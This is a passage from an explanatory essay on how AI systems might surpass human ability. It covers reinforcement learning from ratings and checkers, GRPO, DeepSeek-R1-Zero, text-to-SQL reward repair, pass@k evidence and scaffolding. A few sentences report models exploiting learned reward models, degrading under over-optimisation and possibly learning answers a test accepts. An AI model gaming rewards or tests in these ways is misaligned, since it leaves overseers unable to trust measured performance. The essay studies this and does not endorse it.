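The raters preferred the best model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. Some of this was because its summaries were longer, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. A smaller model trained on ratings, with 1.3 billion weights, was preferred to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with only 43% for an imitator ten times its size. This fits the ceiling argument well, since the imitator ended up slightly below the people it had learned from and the model trained on ratings passed them. The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation, because Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of high-quality summaries for an imitator to learn from.

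Cunningham treats this as a case of tacit knowledge, but he doubts that the human writers were attempting the same task. The raters had explicit criteria, and as far as he could tell the writers had no incentive to meet them. The origin of the data supports his doubt, because the writers were Reddit users summarising their own posts, while the raters judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post. A Reddit user may prefer to be brief or funny, since readers have the full post in front of them.

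In the same paper, raters preferred the first three sentences of articles from a well-known news collection to the human-written summaries, which shows how little it can take to beat a human reference. So Stiennon and colleagues' model beat typical Reddit users at a task those users weren't quite doing, which is at most the weak grade of superhuman. The reward model also only roughly matched people's preferences, and training too hard against it eventually made the summaries worse.

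### Learning from a checker

When a computer can check the answer, the developer doesn't need a reward model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For the remainder problems from the first section, it works like this:

1. The training program picks a division problem and works out the remainder.
2. The model writes several rollouts, each with its own working and final answer. The temperature is high enough for them to differ.
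3. The checker gives a reward of 1 to each rollout with the right remainder and 0 to the others.
4. The program compares each reward with those of the other rollouts.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely, then picks another problem.

A common way to do step 4 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

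$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts get the right remainder. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages add up to zero, so the combined weight of the two correct rollouts equals that of the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign.

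| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on training. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so RLVR needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

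GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a correct rollout contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too, and only comparison with many other rollouts can show that it didn't help. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. None of these steps compares the model's working with a person's, so an unfamiliar method that gives the right remainder gets the same reward as the one taught in schools.

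### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that when models copy human reasoning, their performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". To avoid this, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first finetuning it on worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The company did not use a learned reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

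Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Over 10,400 steps, that is about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% were well above the average human competitor's score, which again is the weak grade.

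During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer. The model began to check its work, reconsider and try other approaches, although this training included no examples of this. Its base model had already been trained on plenty of text in which people do these things. Researchers still disagree about whether such reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

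R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek went back to using some human-style examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1's training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and that one imitation stage used about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. That drop would make sense if the way of writing people prefer isn't quite the one that works best for the model.

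### Repairing the reward for database questions

A more recent case, text-to-SQL, shows how much depends on the checker. The task is to turn an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A checker can run the model's query and test whether it returns the same result as a reference query. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known benchmark, BIRD, which has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 54.89% of the test questions correctly, compared with 92.96% for people. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the leaderboard was still only 82% by August 2026.

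In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) argue that earlier attempts at RLVR used bad training data. Experts checked about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found errors in 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the accompanying hints. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query looked for tweets with more than 10. A language model that helped with the audit was usually right when it flagged an error, but it found only about a quarter of the errors. The experts corrected and rechecked the examples in up to four rounds.

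A wrong reference query does more harm than a missing one, because training then gives the model full reward for reproducing the mistake and none for writing the correct query. After training on the uncorrected data, a model correctly removed duplicate entries in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it, because many reference queries had left duplicates in.

The reward had two further problems. The first was that a wrong query can return the right result by luck. One query averaged item prices instead of order totals, and got the right result only because the customer had always ordered one item at a time. Zhu and Choi used a program that tests whether two queries are equivalent in general, and it rejected an average of 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward. They lowered the reward for such queries from 1 to 0.8 rather than to 0, because the program sometimes makes mistakes. The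 second problem was that the model tended to ignore the hints. For example, it treated "sodium-free" as less than 5 units of sodium when the hint said exactly 0. The new reward took off points unless the model wrote out what each hint required and then checked its query against those requirements.

Zhu and Choi applied this to Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, and called the result ReViSQL. They tested it on 498 BIRD questions with corrected reference queries. The company Arcwise made the first corrections, and in earlier work the ReViSQL researchers fixed further errors. One version of the test keeps the original questions and hints, which are sometimes confusing, and the other corrects those too. The first three rows below follow from the gains they report.

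| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 before this training | 81% | 85% |
| Trained on BIRD's original data, with the new reward | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on repaired data, with the ordinary reward | 89% | 90% |
| Trained on repaired data, with the new reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| The same model, voting over 16 attempts | 93.0% | 94.2% |

Training on the original data made the model worse than it was before, even though there were almost four times as many examples. Reinforcement learning did not free the model from human error, because the reference queries used to judge its answers contained errors. A query that was better than a faulty reference counted as a failure. In Go the rules decide who won, but here the quality of the reference queries limits how good the model can become.

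### ReViSQL against scaffolded systems and frontier models

Most of the leading systems on BIRD rely on scaffolding. They select the relevant parts of the database, generate several queries, repair those that produce errors and choose one. The best of the five open-source systems that Zhu and Choi tested, OpenSearch running on GPT-5.2, scored 82.9% on the original questions and 88.2% on the corrected ones. Before its new training, Kimi-K2.6 scored lower than this, so ReViSQL's lead doesn't come from starting with a stronger model.

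ReViSQL still uses scaffolding. It can send up to five trial queries to the database before it answers, and its best scores come from software that groups 16 answers by their results and picks one from the largest group. Zhu and colleagues don't count this vote as scaffolding, because it needs no separate prompts or further calls to a model, but it is simple scaffolding in the broader sense. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) goes further in combining finetuning with scaffolding. It describes SQL-Trail, which trains a model over several rounds of writing a query, reading the database's response and trying again. The resulting model did better than a version trained on the same data that had to answer in one attempt.

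Voting also raises the cost. A single ReViSQL attempt costs about 3.5 cents, less than the 5.6 cents for an OpenSearch answer, but 16 attempts cost 56 cents. That is still only 12–15% of what Zhu and colleagues paid for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, which scored in the mid-80s.

Part of ReViSQL's advantage over those models may be familiarity with BIRD. Of the 64 failures that Zhu and Choi examined, 44 came from questions with more than one reasonable reading, such as whether "Fresno schools" are those in the city or the county. Practice on thousands of similar questions probably helps a model guess which reading BIRD's writers intended, and a general-purpose model has less chance to learn this. Some of the benefit carries over to other questions. When Zhu and Choi trained another open-weight model on the repaired data, it scored 11.8 percentage points higher on the harder Spider2-SQLite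 benchmark than when they used BIRD's original data, but it still got only 37% of the questions right.

### What the 92.96% measures

"Human-level" here means level with BIRD's annotators, who were data engineers and database students. Each passed an entrance test by getting at least nine out of ten questions right. They then worked through the training and development questions while experts corrected their mistakes, and Li and colleagues used their first unaided answers to the test questions as the human score. The annotators had the same kind of hints as the models. Without hints, people scored 72.37%. The human score is for the annotators as a group, so a model that matches it may still be well behind the best of them.

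The annotators' score of 92.96% is also a proxy because they and ReViSQL answered different questions. The score comes from BIRD's hidden test set, marked against BIRD's own reference queries. Li and colleagues produced those references after the exam by having annotators and experts discuss and correct the answers. If the test set's error rate is close to the one experts found in the training data, some of the annotators' correct answers were marked wrong and some of their mistakes were marked correct. Their score on the 498 repaired questions used to test ReViSQL could be higher or lower than 92.96%, and neither ReViSQL paper reports it.

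ReViSQL scores 93.0% on the original questions, ahead of the human proxy by about a fifth of one question. With 498 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. Zhu and colleagues write that the model "exceeds the human mark", while Zhu and Choi more cautiously call it "statistically indistinguishable" from the proxy.

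## Does reinforcement learning create new ability or bring out what was there?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME 2024. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or to solve reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two, because a problem that a model solves once in a hundred tries has almost the same effect on the score as one it never solves. The difference matters for the human-emulation ceiling because, if reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model picked up from human text, the limits of that text might still apply.

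### Giving the model many tries

A common test is to let the model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Since nobody knows $p$, researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one:

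$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct attempt out of four, for example, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 50\%$.

At a large $k$, pass@k is a generous measure because it credits the model with a solution that turned up once in 256 attempts, even if no user could have picked it out from the other 255. A vote among the attempts would usually miss such a solution. But if a model fails 256 times in a row, probably no one could get a solution from it with a reasonable amount of compute, which is why researchers use pass@k to estimate the limit of what a model can do. This is only a practical limit, since with astronomically many tries even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof.

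Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first on 2% of tries and the second on 1% before training, then the first on 90% and the second on 0.01% afterward.

| | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, before | 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| First problem, after | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
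| Second problem, before | 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |
| Second problem, after | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Average, before | 1.5% | 11% | 60% | 96% |
| Average, after | 45% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

With one try, the trained model looks thirty times better, but from 49 tries on, the base model does better. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it would need about 25,600 tries to match the base model's chance of success with 256.

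### Base models that catch up

Real models can behave like this too, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six problem sets ranging from school exercises to AIME 2024. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts.

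The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six sets. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. The curves were similar for programming and image problems, although the starting models in those tests had already received some finetuning.

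Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it along the way. These are its scores on competition-style problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In its comparison of six training algorithms on this model, one scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries on these problems, and two more scored higher by 0.1 points. On MATH500, an easier set, all six were still slightly ahead.

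One 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A model given many tries could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries. On the school-level set, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the base model had sound reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could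 judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The paper's claim that *all* the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models is harder to accept. Its evidence is that the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the answers the base model itself tends to write. This check covered only two problems, and it averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide the few that matter. A trained model that restates the question at length will look predictable even if the base model was unlikely to produce its one decisive step.

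Pass@k at large $k$ also favours variety. A base model tries many different approaches, while a trained model tends to repeat the one that usually works, so it can score lower at $k=256$ even if its best reasoning has improved. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still scored below the base model, so lost variety seems to be only part of the explanation.

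Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly beat its base model at every $k$ tested. R1 is much larger, and its reasoning contained methods the small model would rarely or never have produced on its own.

### How a rare solution gets lost

As the last section explained, a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, so it learns nothing from problems it has no realistic chance of solving.

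It also happens most of the time for problems that the model solves rarely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer:

| Success rate per try | Groups with no correct rollout |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% |

The second problem in the example above starts at a 1% success rate, so only about one group in thirteen contains a correct answer to reinforce. Zhou argues that such problems account for most of the loss at large $k$. A group with no correct answers has no effect on training. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems keeps making its usual approaches more likely. The rare correct approach may become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it often enough.

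This happens because training samples only a small number of rollouts per problem. If it could average over every possible rollout, it would make a correct solution more likely however rare it was. Sampling more rollouts should therefore help. When Yue and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 32 per problem, pass@k at large $k$ improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

Zhou's remedy is to sort the training problems by whether the base model solves them at least once in eight tries. Training proceeds as usual on the solved problems. On the rest, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model, which protects solutions the base model already had but doesn't add new ones. This method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary training.

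### A few examples from a teacher

To make progress on problems that a model never solves, someone has to give it a start. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with three rounds of the following steps:

1. The model tries each training problem 256 times, and the researchers record how many tries it needs for its first correct answer. They repeat this three times and take the average.
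2. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 tries, and ten that it doesn't solve within 256 but that seem to be just out of reach. A teacher writes out reasoning for these 20 problems, and the model learns to imitate it.
3. Ordinary RLVR follows, on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still gives it enough successes to learn from.

Imitating the teacher only has to raise the success rate on a hard problem from practically zero to a few percent. After that, some groups of rollouts contain a correct one, and reinforcement learning can raise the rate further.

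Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three sets of mathematics problems, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the total fell only to 350 because the models also lost the ability to solve 38 others.

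The averages hide large differences between models. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% and did better than the curriculum, so it doesn't always narrow what a model can do. But it lowered the Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Some starting scores also look suspiciously low. A model that had already learned from R1's reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at pass@1, perhaps because the test cut its answers short or failed to recognise them. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to give answers the test accepts.

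The teacher supplies outside knowledge, so the curriculum isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find new methods unaided. Cai and colleagues compared the whole procedure with ordinary RLVR, and that comparison doesn't show how much the teacher's examples would have achieved alone. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no better model to write the examples, and would have to get them from people, search or the model's own rare successes.

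Longer training might also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, ProRL, which found this effect with prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning. The control seems to matter as much as the length, because in the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell with more training steps.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model may know how to do two things and still be unable to do one after the other. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, that is arguably a new ability. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Each function in the experiment changed a piece of text, and reinforcement learning taught a model to apply one function to the result of another.

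Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) object in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that chaining functions like this is only one kind of composition. They distinguish doing more steps of a familiar kind from combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar structure. Their test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$.

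One study trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 tries, the trained models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of puzzles with six. A second experiment removed every puzzle of the form $A/B + C$ or its four-number extensions from the training data. The smallest model learned to use these forms anyway. Before training, it could already write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget, so what it learned was *when* to use the form.

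Some structures remained difficult. To write $8/(3 - 8/3) = 24$, a model has to write "8 divided by" before it has worked out the bracket. When the smallest model gave an answer of this form, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another. Park and colleagues attribute this to the need to plan ahead, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right.

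He, Li and colleagues tested the other direction, with less encouraging results. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. In a typical sequence, the model starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1 (counting from 0), which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but often did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. When a task required working through several branches and then merging the results, the scores of models trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer.

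Being good at single operations is not enough to complete a long sequence of them reliably, partly because errors add up. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time completes 30 in a row only 21% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that gets each one right 99% of the time. The lists that come up partway through a sequence may also differ from those in the single-operation problems.

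### Choosing between known strategies

Inventing a strategy is a stricter test than combining skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies their model knew beforehand. They gave arithmetic problems in an invented notation to a model with 1.5 billion weights. In half the problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in the other half it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Both kinds of problem can be solved by working either forwards or backwards through the operations, but each strategy is much easier for one kind.

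The researchers first finetuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations, one using only forward solutions, one only backward solutions, and one a random mixture. All three got about 80% right. The researchers then trained each version with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95%.

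The mixed version at first chose a strategy at random, and reinforcement learning taught it which one to use for each problem. It also made fewer mistakes when carrying out a strategy, but this mattered less. The other two versions never found the missing strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns emerge in any of their runs. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark from 2025, led to a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning helped models with harder versions of familiar problems, but it helped much less with problems that combined separately learned skills, and hardly at all with problems that needed an unfamiliar approach.

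These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments trained models on different problems and tested different kinds of novelty. The Countdown models trained on puzzles that required several steps, so training rewarded them for combining steps. The models that failed on sequences of list operations had never trained on such sequences. The "new" forms in Countdown were also ones the model could already write. The forward-only model, however, had to discover a whole strategy that was missing from its finetuning examples, and a wrong answer did not indicate that another strategy existed.

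Chess lets researchers examine individual moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then finetuned them to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for every model in that comparison except the smallest, which had 20 million weights.

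A model's behavior can therefore change even when its pass@k stays flat. The model can gain some moves it practically never played before and lose others, so that the gains and losses roughly cancel in the average. It seems fair to call the gains new in practice, since a move with a tiny probability would never have won the earlier model a game. But the model still had to sample each of these moves during training before reinforcement learning could reward it.

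### Starting models that have already seen reasoning

The question assumes that we can compare the trained model with a base model that learned only from human text. Developers now usually add a stage before reinforcement learning, called mid-training, which continues next-token training on selected text and large amounts of written-out reasoning, much of it from other models. In the December slides *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about these methods, calls such reasoning data "crucial to scaling RL well". He finds it unclear whether a true base model, with minimal ability to reason in writing, still exists, even inside the leading companies.

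In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers why reinforcement learning was working so well. His guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* were Beren Millidge of Zyphra, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news summary of the conversation, Millidge thinks people greatly underestimate mid-training. He said synthetic reasoning data already takes a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's behaviour from that strong starting point.

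Millidge also explained why the last stage is still useful. A model that imitates written reasoning has to match every token, including many that don't affect the answer. A reward carries only one bit of information, but that bit records whether the answer was right, which is what matters. This fits the results above quite well. Imitation provides a range of strategies along with a lot of noise, and training on the reward then favors the strategies that work.

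O'Neill described success rates on single tasks jumping suddenly from 0.5% to 90%. Averaged over dozens of tasks, such jumps look like steady progress. By the pass@k standard, the model can already do a task with a 0.5% success rate, because it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. For someone who needs the task done and can't check 256 answers, the rise to 90% is a new ability.

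Schulman pointed out that models lose variety after reinforcement learning, reusing the same themes and character names when they write stories. This resembles the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured in mathematics, although story writing has no checker that defines success.

A model trained on reasoning data from models that learned by reinforcement learning can contain methods that the earlier models found that way. Lambert gives the example of DeepSeek, which used R1-Zero to supply initial reasoning behaviour for the full R1 run. In a comparison of R1 before and after its own reinforcement learning, this behaviour would count as already there. An ability already in the starting model may therefore not have been learned from people, as nearly all such abilities once were.

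### From small open models to the frontier

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights, and often only one or two billion. The training runs were also short. The longest in the table by Yue and colleagues had 450 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 460,000 rollouts in total. Lambert reports that a recent model called Beam was trained on more than 100 million rollouts, over 200 times as many. He estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pre-training, and that developers train models to act in around a million different environments.

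The zero-signal problem applies at any scale. A frontier developer can sample more rollouts and choose problems of suitable difficulty, but when the only reward is for a correct final answer, the model still learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails. It is much less certain that a trained model stays within its base model's limits at frontier scale, because the evidence comes from short runs, mostly on problems that the model answers in a single turn. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might get past these limits.

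Reinforcement learning could also add less new ability to larger models. In the chess experiments, only the smallest of the four models compared had a sharp rise in pass@16, perhaps because the larger ones already covered more of the solutions. However, as the total computing budget grew, so did the best share to devote to reinforcement learning, which rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-weight model. These figures are for pass@1, so they don't show that reinforcement learning finds anything new.

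The base model's limit at a feasible $k$ is most misleading on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million tries, so it would almost certainly score zero in a test with 256 tries. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate to 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but a feasible number of samples would almost certainly not have included a finished task. Training can also build on itself, since each round changes which attempts the model is likely to make in the next one.

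A trained model could surpass humans even if it never got past its base model's limit. Pass@256 measures how often at least one of a model's 256 attempts at a problem is correct, without reference to human ability. A base model can fail all 256 attempts at a problem that most adults find easy, but it can also, once in a hundred tries, combine facts or steps that no single person would have combined. If reinforcement learning makes that rare attempt the usual one, the result could be better than the best person's answer, even though the model has learned nothing new by the pass@k standard.

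## What can scaffolding get out of a model whose weights stay fixed?

Scaffolding, the software around a model, can use the model's rare successes without training the model to make them common, as long as it has some way to recognise them. Scaffolding can also give the model more time, break its work into parts or pass some of the work to other programs.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest scaffold has the model think for longer by drafting, criticising and redoing its answer. Cotton-Barratt argues that reflection could take a model past human level because people often don't have time to reflect, and so act on snap judgements. If a model's quick answers are about as good as a person's, and it benefits from reflection as people do, its considered answers should be better than the ones people usually give.

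He suggests that this method might take a model only as far as careful groups of people can go. If so, such a model would beat a busy doctor, but perhaps not a panel of doctors with a month to spend on one patient. Cotton-Barratt thinks the important question is whether a system's answers keep improving however much time it gets to think. In 2023 he thought that humanity as a whole probably passes this test and that language models probably didn't.

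The model reviewing a draft has the same weights as the model that wrote it, so if it has learned something false, it will probably miss the mistake in every round of review. People who reflect for a long time also look things up, run experiments and ask each other, so their answers draw on new information as well as extra thought.

### Voting

In voting, the software runs the model several times and returns the most common answer, as it did for R1-Zero and ReViSQL. The model doesn't have to judge its own work. Like a low temperature, voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, so a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts has practically no chance of being returned.

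More elaborate scaffolds don't always beat a vote. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared voting with scaffolds that three automated search methods had designed for AIME questions, all using the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano. Each search kept the scaffold that did best on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of these scaffolds fell by more than 10%, while that of a simple vote fell by about 5%, leaving the vote more accurate. The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by chance on a small test. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising candidates before choosing one, they found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten attempts.

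### Repeated attempts with a checker

A checker can find the answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

At one cent per attempt, this would cost $50. Pass@k measures the same chance, but here the checker also picks out the successful attempt for the user.

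The calculation assumes that the model has a 0.1% chance on this problem. A model that scores 0.1% on a large test may instead solve one problem in a thousand every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts won't help. The checker also has to be very accurate. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, 5,000 attempts will produce about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time.

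Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu worked with ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question from 1983, whether a well-known optimisation method by Yurii Nesterov always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and potentially useful steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt, which a scaffold with a checker does automatically. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work, and of the full result a few days later.

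### Splitting a task into steps

Checking is even more useful when a task has many steps, because the software can catch an error before later steps depend on it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 50 steps of a task with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$. If a checker detects every error and the model retries each failed step once, with an independent 2% chance of error, a step fails only $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$ of the time. The model then completes all 50 steps about 98% of the time.

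| | Success per step | All 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 98% | 36% |
| Checker finds every error, retry works 98% of the time | 99.96% | 98% |
| Checker finds half of the errors, retry works 98% of the time | 98.98% | 60% |
| Checker finds every error, retry works half of the time | 99% | 61% |

The last row is realistic when errors aren't independent, since a step the model got wrong once is often hard for it.

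Mathematical proofs suit this method well. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a scaffold that translates written proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The scaffold split the proofs from two research papers into small statements, as many as 147 for one pair of problems, and had a model prove each one. This produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems. Without checking, a model that got each statement right 98% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 147 right. The papers had already supplied the arguments, so the result is evidence that a scaffold can carry out very long tasks accurately, and much weaker evidence that it can find new proofs.

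Splitting a task also keeps the input to each call short. Models get worse as their input grows, even when they could handle each part of it separately. A recursive language model (RLM) is a scaffold that keeps the long input outside the model, in a programming environment. Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place. The main model doesn't have to read them all, because it writes a short program that divides the questions into batches, sends each batch to a fresh copy of a model to label, and adds up the results.

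*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests how well this carries over to longer tasks ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on short tasks, with and without various scaffolds, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model without a scaffold often did better on the short tasks, but the RLM did better on the long ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a longer task gives the RLM more calls of a familiar kind, but gives the model without a scaffold an input unlike anything it trained on. A scaffold that could run code but couldn't call other copies of the model also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but did poorly when the model had to read and interpret many pieces of text.

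The weights changed in this experiment, so it doesn't show what an RLM can do with a model whose weights stay fixed. It does suggest that a scaffold can let a model apply what it has learned to much larger tasks.

### Tools, and a scaffold that could run any program

Tools let other software do what the model does badly, such as the long division in the first section's remainder problem.

Scaffolding can do more than bring out a model's latent potential. In Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment, for example, a language model carries out the steps of a conventional AI program. If the program were a chess engine much stronger than any person, the model's own ability at chess wouldn't limit how well the system played.

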